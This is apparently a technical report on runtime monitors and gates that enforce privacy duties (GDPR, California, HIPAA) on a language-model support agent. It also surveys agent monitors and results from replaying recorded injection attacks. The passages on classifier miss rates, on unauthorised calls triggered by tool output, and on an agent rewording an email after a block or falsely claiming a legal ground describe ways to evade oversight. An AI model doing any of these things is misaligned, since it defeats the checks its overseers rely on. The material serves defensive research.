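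Whether the shop can require delivery depends on the version of F. Under F-before, the gate can block `share_with_vendor` until a receipt arrives. The monitor does not need to make the receipt arrive, because it can refuse to allow sharing without one. It could even wait until Alice clicks "I agree that the courier may have my address", but a click is weak evidence that she understood, and customers who ignore their messages would get no parcels.

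F-deadline is harder to enforce because, once the agent has shared the address, the monitor cannot make a receipt arrive within three days. It could guarantee compliance only by blocking all sharing. As with deletion, the shop could instead require only repeated attempts to get a receipt, through a different channel each day until one arrives or the three days are over.

If the agent writes the notice, the logged event may be correct even though the notice names the wrong company. A monitor can avoid this error by filling in a fixed template from the arguments of the sharing call.

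### The trade-off for a fallible classifier

Ray's theorem about gates and safety properties assumes the classifier is always right. A real classifier typically gives each email a score, and the gate blocks emails that score at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless emails but misses more violations. The classifier's *error curve* shows the lowest rate of false blocks for each rate of misses.

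Ray's second theorem states that this curve is the best trade-off a gate can achieve from a fixed source of information. If the gate's only information is the classifier's score, no threshold or further processing of the score can beat the curve. The best rule may include some randomness. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result about the best test for distinguishing two cases.

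For an illustration, take the artificial judge that Ray uses to check the theory. Its scores follow one bell curve for harmless actions and another for violations, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart. This gives the following choices:

| Violations missed | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

Adding a second judge and blocking an email whenever either one flags it does not solve this problem. Suppose each judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 20% of harmless emails. Together they miss between 0% and 5% of violations and wrongly block between 20% and 40% of harmless emails, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

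More information can help a judge distinguish authorised calls from unauthorised ones. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In one call of each pair, the instruction came from the user. In the other, it came from text returned by a tool, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge given only the call cannot do better than guessing. When also given the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave both calls the same score in every pair.

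### A 5% miss rate over 20 emails

Small error rates add up over a run. Let β be the share of violations that the gate misses, and suppose its errors are independent. The probability that at least one violation gets through in *H* emails is

```
1 − (1 − β)^H        if every email is a violation
1 − (1 − q·β)^H      if each is a violation with probability q
```

If β = 5% and all 20 emails contain personal data for unapproved addresses, the probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only one email in ten is a violation, it is about 10%. For 1,000 emails with the same share of violations, it is more than 99%.

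To bring the 64% down to 5%, the gate could miss only about 0.26% of violations. To reach that miss rate, the artificial judge would have to block about 62% of harmless emails.

Independence is a strong assumption. If an agent sends the same email 20 times, each copy may get the same score, and the gate would then stop either all of them or none.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

The shop does not know its classifier's true miss rate, but it can choose a threshold using a sample of known violations. Ray does this with *conformal risk control*, which requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For *n* known violations and a target miss rate τ, the rule is:

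```
k = (n + 1) · τ, rounded down
threshold = the k-th lowest of the n scores
if k = 0, block everything
```

For example, with 99 known violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. If the next violation resembles the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 possible positions relative to theirs. The gate misses the violation only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the 99, which happens at most 5% of the time.

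For a run of *H* steps, dividing the target by *H* keeps the total probability of a missed violation within the limit, even if the errors are not independent. This takes a lot of data. With a limit of 5% over 20 steps, the target for each step is 0.25%, so the shop needs at least 399 known violations. With fewer, *k* is zero and the gate meets the guarantee only by blocking every email.

The shop could instead calibrate on complete runs, which removes the division by *H*. It would then need at least 19 runs for a 5% limit, but they would have to resemble future runs as a whole.

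The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more than 5%. It may stop holding if the emails change, for instance because the shop starts selling in another country, and it doesn't limit false blocks.

### Measurements of 23 judges

Ray had 23 models score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 harmful. The models saw only the instructions, without any history, and looked for policy violations in general. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how well such models would recognise personal data in emails.

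A common measure of a judge is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing would score 0.5. The 23 judges scored from 0.660 to 0.858, all well below the 0.96 that the artificial judge would score. Larger models were not consistently better, though with so few items the test could have missed moderate differences.

Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the items and tested it on the other half. With a target miss rate of 5%, the rule blocked everything for all 23 judges, because the calibration half contained too few violations. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the margin of error extended to 26.4%, so the data do not show that it met the target.

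A separate set of 60 labelled tool calls was much easier. With a target of 10%, the 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls, while the 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58% of them. How much a shop loses to false blocks therefore depends heavily on its mix of emails, which it would have to test.

### What the agent does after a block

These calculations assume that blocking an email has no effect on what the agent proposes next. But an agent that learns of the block may give up, remove the personal data or try a different wording.

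In Ray's two-step example, two agents behave identically without a gate, and the judge has the same error curve for both. After a block, one agent proposes something harmless, while the other may propose a new violation. To rule out all violations, the gate has to block the second agent again, which will sometimes stop a harmless proposal. Testing without the gate can't reveal this difference between the agents, so the shop has to test its agent with the gate running.

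A gate may also do better if it uses the agent's earlier proposals. In another small model, where the agent makes a second proposal after a block, Ray compared gates that allowed a violation in at most 5% of runs. The best gate that used the full history blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for one that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. These figures were calculated exactly for an invented agent, but nobody knows the probabilities of a real agent's reactions in advance.

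### "Enforced" relative to a predicate

A monitor guarantees that the recorded events satisfy a formula. Whether the real events also satisfy it depends on which events the log omits and which it wrongly includes. In D, a deletion request creates a duty and a deletion fulfils it. If the log contains every real request and only deletions that happened, a trace that satisfies D shows that the shop deleted the data in time. Extra requests in the log cause unnecessary deletions, and unrecorded deletions cause repeated ones, but neither leaves a real request unmet.

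The same reasoning applies to the other rules. For B and C, the log must include every use and revocation, and must not include consent that nobody gave. For F, it must include every instance of sharing, and must not include a notice that was never sent. For A, the classifier must detect all personal data. The shop can design its events to err in the harmless direction, for example by recording a deletion only after every data store has confirmed it.

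For A, the harmless error is blocking too much email, and the error curve determines how much more the gate must block. Unless the gate blocks everything or its classifier makes no misses, the shop can claim only a probability. For example, it might claim that at most 5% of runs will contain a forbidden email, on average over calibration samples, as long as future violations resemble the ones it collected. The claim also depends on how people labelled the sample. If they did not count a customer's order history as personal data, the gate may let it through without the shop ever recording a miss.

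## Privacy law, requirement by requirement

The shop wrote requirements A to G for itself, so it could give D a definite deadline and leave out exceptions. Privacy laws are vaguer. The GDPR requires organisations to erase data "without undue delay" and to keep it "no longer than is necessary", with exceptions to both. Before a monitor can enforce such a duty, someone has to decide what these words require in a particular case.

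### The periods in force

The EU is revising the GDPR, but none of the periods had changed by early November 2026. The European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, national governments agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own. *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, a Diario Sabemos analysis from 3 November 2026, found that no right or obligation had changed so far.

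An organisation that discovers a data breach now has 72 hours to notify the regulator. The Commission's proposal would extend this to 96 hours, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. It would also raise the threshold for reporting. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains that organisations must now report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, whereas under the proposal they would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. The longer period would change one number in a monitor's formula, but people would still have to decide whether a breach must be reported before the formula applies, and they would have to use the new threshold.

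### Twelve duties

The table below covers nine duties from the GDPR and three from US law, including one from HIPAA, the health information law. "Deadline" means the duty is a safety property if time keeps advancing, as with D.

| Duty | Wording, in short | Formal class | Power the monitor needs | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and purpose (GDPR Arts. 5(1)(b), 6, 7) | Use data only for stated purposes, with consent or on another legal ground | Safety, if each use has a purpose label | Block uses | Whether the consent was free and the legal ground is valid |
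| Access (Arts. 12, 15) | Give people a copy of their data; respond within one month | Deadline | Produce and send the copy | Checking identity; protecting other people's data |
| Rectification (Arts. 12, 16) | Correct inaccurate data "without undue delay" | Deadline, once someone sets one | Change the data | Deciding which version is accurate |
| Erasure (Arts. 12, 17) | Erase data "without undue delay" if a listed ground applies | Deadline, once someone sets one | Delete | Whether a ground or an exception applies |
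| Telling recipients about erasure (Art. 19) | Tell each recipient, unless impossible or disproportionately hard | Liveness; deadline, once someone sets one | Send notices | What effort is disproportionate |
| Restriction (Art. 18) | Store the data but do not use it otherwise, with exceptions | Safety | Block uses | Whether the person qualifies; exceptions |
| Objection (Art. 21) | Stop, unless compelling grounds override the objection; always stop direct marketing | Safety | Block uses | Weighing the grounds |
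| Storage limitation (Art. 5(1)(e)) | Keep identifiable data "no longer than is necessary" | Liveness; deadline, once someone sets one | Delete | Choosing the period |
| Breach notice (Art. 33) | Notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible | Deadline | Send the notice | Recognising the breach and judging the risk |
| Deletion by a business (California) | Delete within 45 days of a verifiable request; one 45-day extension | Deadline | Delete | Verifying the request; exceptions |
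| Deletion by a data broker (California) | Fetch requests at least every 45 days; delete within 45 days | Deadline | Fetch requests and delete | Matching requests to records; exceptions |
| Breach notice (HIPAA) | Notify the people affected within 60 days of discovery | Deadline | Send notices | Deciding what counts as a breach and when discovery occurred |

A gate that can only block calls can enforce three of the twelve requirements: consent and purpose, restriction, and objection. The other nine require the monitor to take other actions itself.

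The data-broker duty has applied since August 2026. California runs a website where a person can send one deletion request to every registered broker. A broker may take 45 days to fetch the request and another 45 to act on it, so deletion can take 90 days. The broker must then keep deleting any new data about that person at least every 45 days. This duty never ends, but it is a safety property because each missed 45-day period completes a bad prefix. The broker must also keep a record of whose data to delete.

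The GDPR's breach deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, while HIPAA's runs from the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. An investigator may therefore decide in March that HIPAA's 60 days began in January, so a monitor that starts counting when staff log the breach can miss the deadline even if it works as programmed.

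### Enforcing the GDPR in web applications

*Enforcing the GDPR*, the 2023 study by Hublet and colleagues that uses the tagging system described earlier, covers the first seven duties in the table. Its monitor has these powers:

| Power | Events |
|---|---|
| Block | Using a data item for a purpose |
| Cause | Granting access, erasing, rectifying, telling another company about an erasure |
| Only observe | Consent, revocation, requests and objections by users; collecting and sharing data; claiming a legal ground |

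The monitor enforces the requirements on consent and purpose, restriction, and objection by blocking uses of data, and it enforces the other four by causing events. Users set their preferences in a browser extension and send requests from a dashboard, so the application cannot fake their consent.

The monitor counts data as "used" only when it influences an output, although the GDPR's definition of processing covers almost anything done with data. Hublet and colleagues argue that this misses little, because data that never affects an output can hardly be necessary. Using it would therefore break the data minimisation rule, which they do not try to enforce.

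Legal grounds for using data are a larger gap. An application can claim one, such as a contract, with a single command. The system records the claim and allows the use without checking whether the claim is valid, because no program can check that. If the shop connected its support agent to such a system, it would have to deny the agent access to this command. Otherwise the agent could use data without the required consent by claiming a contract.

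A monitor using the formula for objections would enforce the legal duty, but it would also block lawful uses. Once a user has objected to a claimed legal ground for using an item of data, the formula blocks every later use of that item, whatever the purpose and even if the user consents again. Under the GDPR, an organisation may continue if it has compelling grounds, and an objection to marketing does not stop it from using the same data for a delivery.

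Hublet and colleagues rebuilt three existing applications in their system. The line counts leave out page templates:

| Application | Ordinary version | Rebuilt version | Additional privacy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitwit+, for short public messages | 121 lines | 140 lines | 16 lines |
| Conf, for managing conference papers | 284 lines | 312 lines | 47 lines |
| HIPAA, for health records | 136 lines | 142 lines | 25 lines |

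Much of the privacy code makes the remaining data consistent after a deletion. In Minitwit+, for example, erasing a message's text should remove the whole message. A corrected message should also be marked "edited".

On a laptop, with each measurement repeated 100 times, ordinary requests such as posting a message took less than 75 milliseconds, up to ten times as long as without privacy enforcement. Waiting for the monitor's decisions took 70% to 90% of the time. Pages that listed every paper or patient also took at most ten times as long. Such delays would add little to a support agent's response time, since a language model usually takes much longer to choose a tool call. But the programs tested were small and written in a special language, and the study did not test an application that contains a language model.

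### What the 66% counts

According to Hublet and colleagues, the GDPR articles their approach could cover appeared in 66% of the violations on enforcementtracker.com, a public list of GDPR fines, as of May 2023. They call this a rough estimate of the maximum coverage.

The 66% figure does not mean that the system would have prevented two thirds of the violations. It includes articles for which the system offers only "a technical starting point", such as those on transparency, privacy by design and record-keeping. A case can also cite several articles, so one involving both missing consent and poor security may count towards the 66% even though the system addresses only the consent. Finally, the list contains violations that regulators found and punished, and undetected violations may differ.

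Three provisions that the system cannot enforce each appear in at least 5% of cases: security of processing (22%), data minimisation (10%) and storage limitation (9%). The storage limitation figure is doubtful because the paper cites Art. 5(1)(f), which requires organisations to keep data secure, instead of Art. 5(1)(e). If the count followed the article number, the 9% refers to security failures, not to data kept too long.

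### What a passive monitor can check

A passive monitor needs no power over events, only a log of them. In their 2019 study, Arfelt and colleagues went through all 99 articles of the GDPR to find out which of them such a monitor could check. They set aside three groups:

- Articles that do not concern a single organisation's compliance, such as those on regulators and penalties.
- Articles about how an organisation is run, such as appointing a data protection officer.
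- Articles that depend on the content of communications or data, such as whether information is clear or accurate.

Formulae exist for the remaining provisions, which cover lawful processing, withdrawal of consent, information at collection, access, erasure, restriction, objection, data minimisation and storage limitation. A monitor can check all of these except the last two, whose formulae have no bad prefixes (finite sequences of events that violate the formula whatever happens next).

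Neither Arfelt and colleagues' monitor nor the later one in *Enforcing the GDPR* covers minimisation or storage limitation. Only the later monitor covers rectification. It replaces the old value with whatever the user enters, whereas Arfelt and colleagues treated rectification as a question of content. Accepting whatever the user enters works for a misspelt street name, but a customer should not be able to change an unpaid bill to zero.

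Arfelt and colleagues also left out breach notices, arguing that such events do not happen at scale. That is a reason not to automate an audit, but a monitor can easily check a 72-hour deadline once staff have logged when they became aware of the breach.

Both studies cite Art. 17(2) as the source of the duty to tell recipients about an erasure. That paragraph covers data that an organisation has made public, and requires only reasonable steps. Art. 19 requires the organisation to tell each company that received the data. The two duties have different exceptions, so an organisation that copies these formulae should check which duty it is enforcing.

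Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulae on the log of a Danish foundation that awards grants. It contained 12,151 events from 587 applications between 2013 and 2015, before the GDPR applied. The log had no events called "consent" or "use", so they first translated its entries. For instance, "application received" became consent, because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a box. The monitor then found 17 violations:

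| Violations | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | An applicant's bank account number was in use before the grant was approved |
| 1 | The foundation paid a grant that the log never showed as approved |
| 8 | An applicant withdrew an application, but the foundation never deleted it |
| 1 | The log recorded a payment after the application's data should have been gone |

The undeleted applications and the late payment entry both violate the formulae as written, but the applications show a missing process, while the payment entry may be only a bookkeeping mistake. Arfelt and colleagues propose using the monitor to check that every required message was sent, and leaving the content of messages to human auditors, who can inspect samples.

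### Converting 966 formulae

The DAPRECO knowledge base already expressed most of the GDPR in logic, which made it a possible source of rules for a monitor. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet and colleagues automatically converted all 966 of its formulae into MFOTL and found unclear events, unused variables and mistakes about time in the formulae.

Their main example is Art. 7(1), under which an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it. Reduced to the part that matters, the original and the corrected formula are:

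```
Original:   (processes AND consents)       IMPLIES can_demonstrate
Corrected:  (processes AND ONCE consents)  IMPLIES can_demonstrate
```

In the original formula, the duty applies only if the person consents at the same moment the organisation processes the data. If Alice consented on Monday and the shop used her data on Tuesday, the shop would not have to demonstrate anything. Legal experts had reviewed this formula as part of DAPRECO's validation. Hublet and colleagues suspect the experts missed the error because nobody had documented what the events meant and because the original logic represents time in a complicated way.

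WhyEnf, the monitor that can act before clock ticks, accepted the corrected formula. A monitor can enforce this formula transparently by blocking data processing whenever the organisation cannot show consent.

Hublet and colleagues reviewed the converted rules for seven articles. They do not report how many of the 966 formulae a monitor could enforce. No legal experts took part in this case study either. A tool can check whether a formula is enforceable, but lawyers have to check whether it matches the law, and engineers have to check whether the software reports its events correctly.

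### "Without undue delay"

Art. 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" and sets no fixed time limit. Art. 12(3) gives an organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about a request. Many summaries give one month as the deadline for the erasure itself, and both *Enforcing the GDPR* and the 2019 study use 30 days.

A shop that could delete a record in a minute but always waited until day 30 would satisfy D, yet a regulator might call the delay undue. Hublet and colleagues therefore offer two formulae, one requiring immediate erasure and one allowing up to 30 days, and suggest that immediate erasure may be closer to the spirit of the law. A sensible deadline for the shop depends on how long it needs to check a request and finish any open refund. If that usually takes four days, the shop could have the monitor delete the record after seven.

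The number of days in a one-month deadline varies. A request that arrives on 1 February is due by 1 March, which is 28 days later in most years, so a 30-day formula can be two days late. The simplest solution is to use 28 days for every request.

The GDPR also allows an extension of two further months for complex or numerous requests, if the organisation informs the person of the extension and the reasons within the first month. With days as the unit, and 89 days as the shortest possible three months, this becomes:

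```
requests(user) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,28] (answers(user) OR extends(user))
requests(user) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,89] answers(user)
```

Here `extends` means telling the user about the extension. If the monitor could send extension notices freely, it could meet the first deadline for every request by sending one, even when the request takes a minute to answer. The monitor should therefore send a notice only after staff have decided on the extension and recorded the reason. California's rule for businesses has the same structure, with deadlines of 45 and 90 days.

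The GDPR requires breach notices within 72 hours "where feasible", and an organisation may notify later if it explains the delay. A formula with a strict 72-hour limit is therefore stricter than the law. The stricter limit seems worthwhile, since the GDPR allows an organisation to supply the details in stages. The monitor could send a short first notice at hour 70 unless staff had already sent one or had recorded that the breach was unlikely to harm anyone.

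### Exceptions

An organisation may refuse to erase data that it needs for certain purposes, including legal claims and duties under EU or national law. Arfelt and colleagues left these exceptions out of their formula because deciding whether one applies takes human judgement. A monitor with that formula would delete invoices that the shop has to keep for the tax authorities.

One remedy is to add an event that only authorised staff can record:

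```
requests_deletion(user, item) IMPLIES
     EVENTUALLY[0,7] (deletes(user, item) OR exempts(user, item))
```

If nobody decides within seven days, the monitor deletes the item. This default protects Alice from a shop that ignores her request, but the shop cannot recover the item if it decides too late to keep it. The shop could reduce the risk by blocking all uses of the item as soon as the request arrives and alerting staff on day 3. It could also exempt whole categories in advance, such as invoices under a set age, so that staff review only unusual cases.

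Staff have to specify which item each exception to deletion covers. If they could exempt only a whole customer, keeping Alice's one unpaid invoice would mean keeping her chat history and medical notes in the database too.

The EU may make it easier for organisations to refuse some requests. In October, national governments agreed a position that would simplify how organisations deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), though someone would still have to decide which requests are excessive.

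### Choosing a retention period

Arfelt and colleagues formalise storage limitation as "every item collected is eventually deleted", which is requirement E, so a fixed retention period gives the monitor a deadline it can enforce.

The organisation has to choose that period. Under the GDPR's recitals, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) should set time limits for erasure or periodic review. It must also tell people how long it will keep their data or how it decides this. The agent should not choose the period, and the developer who writes the formula should choose it only if the organisation has given them that job.

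Different items need different retention periods. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery and uses the delivery address only for parcels and returns. It could require deletion of the address within 60 days of delivery, which leaves time for a late parcel. Tax law may require the shop to keep invoices for years, while the shop might need chat transcripts only until a complaint is closed.

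Counting the 60 days from delivery fits the purpose better than counting from collection, but if a parcel never arrives, the count never starts and the rule never requires the shop to delete the address. The shop therefore needs a second rule, such as deleting every delivery address within a year of collecting it.

The shop can follow a well-chosen retention period and still violate the law. If Alice cancels her order on day 2, the shop may no longer need her address, and keeping it for a year would then violate Art. 5(1)(e) even though the shop's own rules allow it. The shop could add cancellation as another trigger, but it cannot list every event that makes data unnecessary, so someone should review the periods from time to time.

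### A deletion request against a court order

In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in the copyright litigation brought by the New York Times and other publishers, who wanted the logs as possible evidence. It applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. A district judge upheld the order in June, and the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

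Suppose a user deleted a chat on 1 June. Treating OpenAI's 30-day practice as a rule, the two requirements were:

```
Delete:    ALWAYS (requests_deletion(chat) IMPLIES
                     EVENTUALLY[0,30] deletes(chat))
Preserve:  ALWAYS (deletes(chat) IMPLIES
                     NOT (NOT lifts_order SINCE orders_preservation))
```

The last line means that no preservation order is in force. On 1 June, it was still possible to comply with both "Preserve" and "Delete", because the court could have lifted the order within the 30 days. But a monitor can only observe what a court does, not control it. On 1 July, with the order still in force, deleting the chat would have violated "Preserve", and keeping it past the end of the day would have violated "Delete".

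A monitor can enforce either rule alone, by causing deletions for one or blocking them for the other. It cannot enforce both, because the court's decision determines whether any trace can still comply with both. Deleting chats immediately would help only with requests that arrive before the order. It would also be risky, because parties in US courts must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

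The law may remove the conflict. California allows a business to keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, so the business does not have to delete data covered by the order. The GDPR is harder to apply. Its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, not an order from a US court. Its exception for legal claims might apply, but only if keeping the data is necessary for those claims. Lawyers could disagree about whether it is necessary to keep chats by millions of people who have nothing to do with the case, and the formula cannot be written until that question is settled.

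### What the monitor can do about it

Some conflicts between requirements are predictable enough to settle in advance. In the web system of Hublet and colleagues, a data item may combine input from two users. If one of them asks for access, showing the item could reveal the other's data without consent. The system always gives consent priority, so it leaves such items out of the copy it provides.

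The shop could adopt a similar rule for court orders: a preservation order overrides a deletion request for the items it covers. Preserving is the safer default while lawyers decide, because the shop can delete a preserved item later but cannot recover a deleted one. Suppose that a court orders the shop to keep its chat logs six days after Alice's request:

| Day | Event | What the monitor does |
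|---|---|---|
| 4 | Alice revokes consent and requests deletion | Blocks uses of her data and starts the 30-day period |
| 10 | Staff record the court order | Blocks deletion of her chats and alerts staff to the conflict |
| 20 | Lawyers confirm that the order covers chats only | Keeps the deadline for her customer record |
| 30 | Staff approve an explanation for Alice | Sends it to her |
| 34 | The deadline arrives | Deletes her customer record |
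| 100 | The court lifts the order | Starts a new period for deleting her chats |

The monitor can detect the conflict on day 10, 24 days before the deadline. If it checked for conflicts only when a deletion was due, staff would have to consult a lawyer that same evening.

Between day 10 and day 100, the shop keeps the chats, but the agent cannot read them. The shop can move them to separate storage that the agent has no credentials for, and let only the people handling the lawsuit open them. This complies with the order and protects Alice from most further uses of her data, but it does not give her the deletion she asked for. The GDPR therefore requires the shop to give her its reasons within one month and tell her how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

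The monitor also has to keep Alice's request open until the court order ends. If it closed the request on day 34 because the order overrode it, nothing would trigger the deletion on day 100, and the shop would keep her chats indefinitely.

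## What current agent monitors enforce

The shop's monitor can carry Alice's request through a court order only if it stores the request for months and acts on days when no agent is running. Researchers' monitors for language-model agents mostly work within a single run, stepping in when the agent proposes a call or finishes its task. None of the systems below has a documented way to act at a deadline. They differ a good deal in how much history they use and how they respond to a violation.

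### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. One of their rules is for an assistant that can send money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The `!` means "not", so the monitor asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. The monitor can also stop the agent, have the language model reconsider its plan, or use `invoke_action` to carry out an action the rule's author chose in advance. A proposed action, a change in the environment, or the end of the agent's task can trigger a rule.

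The condition is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. It can therefore check earlier steps, but the developer has to code those checks because the language has no operators like `ONCE` or `SINCE`.

Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Two categories account for 58 of the unflagged programs, which turned out not to contain the flaw being checked for. Outside those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Acting as the user, the researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

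A simulated household robot no longer carried out any of the hazardous tasks in the test, but it also completed fewer of the safe ones (54.3%, down from 58.6%). Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Rules written by a language model were less reliable. For example, one rule, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

For D and F, `invoke_action` is the most useful response because it can add a call that the agent did not propose. In the published example rules for the coding agent and the robot, the only responses are asking the user and stopping the agent.

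### Agent-C: looking for a compliant continuation

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, whose rules refer directly to the order of tool calls. Here is one for a retail agent, with its last condition put into words:

```
Before(get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
       find_user_id_by_email(email = e),
       the lookup succeeded and returned the owner of order o)
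```

Before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up a customer by email, and that customer must own the order. `True` means the rule covers every order. Agent-C checks ownership by comparing the result of the earlier lookup with the shop's database.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and checks whether any continuation would satisfy the rules. It does this with a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If no continuation would satisfy the rules, the call completes a bad prefix, and Agent-C has the model generate a different call. With open-weight models, it can go back to an earlier point in the text of the call, but with commercial models it has to prompt again. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead. Ray classes Agent-C as a gate that can replace calls, so it can enforce only safety properties.

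Agent-C also has rules about the future. The shop could write F as

```
After(share_with_vendor(customer = c1), True,
      notify_user(customer = c2), c1 == c2)
```

Agent-C would allow the sharing, because the agent could still notify Alice afterward. It would block the sharing only if another rule prevented the notice. If the agent then tried to finish without notifying Alice, Agent-C would end the session in an error state and would not send the notice itself.

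Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They report 100% compliance, which is expected because they prove that every call Agent-C accepts keeps the trace compliant with the rules. With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed while following the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The smaller model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of the retail tasks without a monitor, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C.

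An agent can comply with a rule and still violate the policy behind it. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or "an existing gift card", but the formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`. It would therefore allow a refund to a card that does not exist, unless the refund tool checks that the card exists.

### A shield with time windows

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* describes a monitor for agents that plan missions such as medical evacuations. It tries out each proposed call on a copy of the mission's state and executes the call only if the rules on place, time and text permit it. In the notation used so far, the rule for launching an aircraft is roughly

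```
launches(m) IMPLIES
     ONCE[0,w] clears(m) AND ONCE[0,w] authorises(m)
 AND (urgent(m) IMPLIES ONCE[0,1 hour] reports_casualty(m))
```

where `m` is the mission and `w` is how long a clearance or authorisation stays valid. In simulation, a planner that did not know the policy reached a violating state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. In four out of five runs with a refusal, the planner still found a compliant way to finish.

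The last line of the rule comes from a duty to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour, but here it is a condition on launching. Once the hour has passed, the rule forbids the launch, and leaving the casualty in place complies with the rule.

The same monitor has a data-retention rule that forbids an agent from deleting the last copy of a record unless someone has recently authorised the deletion. D, by contrast, requires the agent to delete.

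### Language models as temporal monitors

Instead of writing formulas, a developer could ask a language model to read the log and find violations. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, compared this approach with a formal monitor called TRAC. They give the example of a company that must eventually pay every valid invoice:

```
ALWAYS (invoice IMPLIES EVENTUALLY paid)
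```

In TRAC, a language model only labels each step with simple facts, such as "an invoice arrived". An algorithm then rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run has to satisfy. After an invoice arrives, this is

```
EVENTUALLY paid AND ALWAYS (invoice IMPLIES EVENTUALLY paid)
```

Once the company pays, the first part of the formula disappears. TRAC gives one of three verdicts: "satisfied", "violated" or "not violated or satisfied yet". For this rule the verdict is always "not violated or satisfied yet", because a late payment and a new unpaid invoice are always possible. The remaining formula is more useful than the verdict because it shows whether a payment is outstanding.

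The researchers had agents deliver packages, cook meals and run science experiments in text-based simulations, with rules about the order of events. They compared how well different methods found rule violations in the logs across 40 runs. TRAC with a small model as its labeller did better than the largest models judging the logs directly. Giving those judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble following the order of events rather than recognising each one.

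In a second test, models had to judge whether one random event, such as a red oval next to a deer, ever followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and did little better than guessing with longer gaps. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell with distance when the rule was more complex, and when they had to check up to 20 complex rules at once. The models could not use tools for temporal reasoning, and newer models may do better, so these thresholds are likely to change.

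TRAC can also intervene before a violation happens. It samples what the agent might do in the next three steps. If a violation looks likely, it can choose the best of five outputs, remind the agent of the rule, or take the next step from a model told only to follow the rules. In each environment, every model Alamdari and colleagues tested broke the rules less often with at least one of these methods. But the methods don't eliminate violations, and an unpaid invoice would never trigger them, because when the rule sets no deadline for payment, there is no violation to predict.

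### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests rules offline by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, a passive monitor for MFOTL. The runs come from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. Replaying shows which calls a rule would have flagged, but not what the agent would have done if a call had been blocked.

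The study's five general rules require an approval before risky actions. They flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs. The history of a run contributed almost nothing to these results. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and never gets a chance to approve an action, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, as a keyword filter would have.

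Two other rules did need history. One allows payments only to payees who already appear in the account data, and the other allows emails only to people in the user's contacts:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: no payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: no payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: no sending or sharing without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
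| Office work: no email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

There were only 25 ordinary banking runs and 46 ordinary office runs. When runs from many models were combined, the history rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs, and added no new ones.

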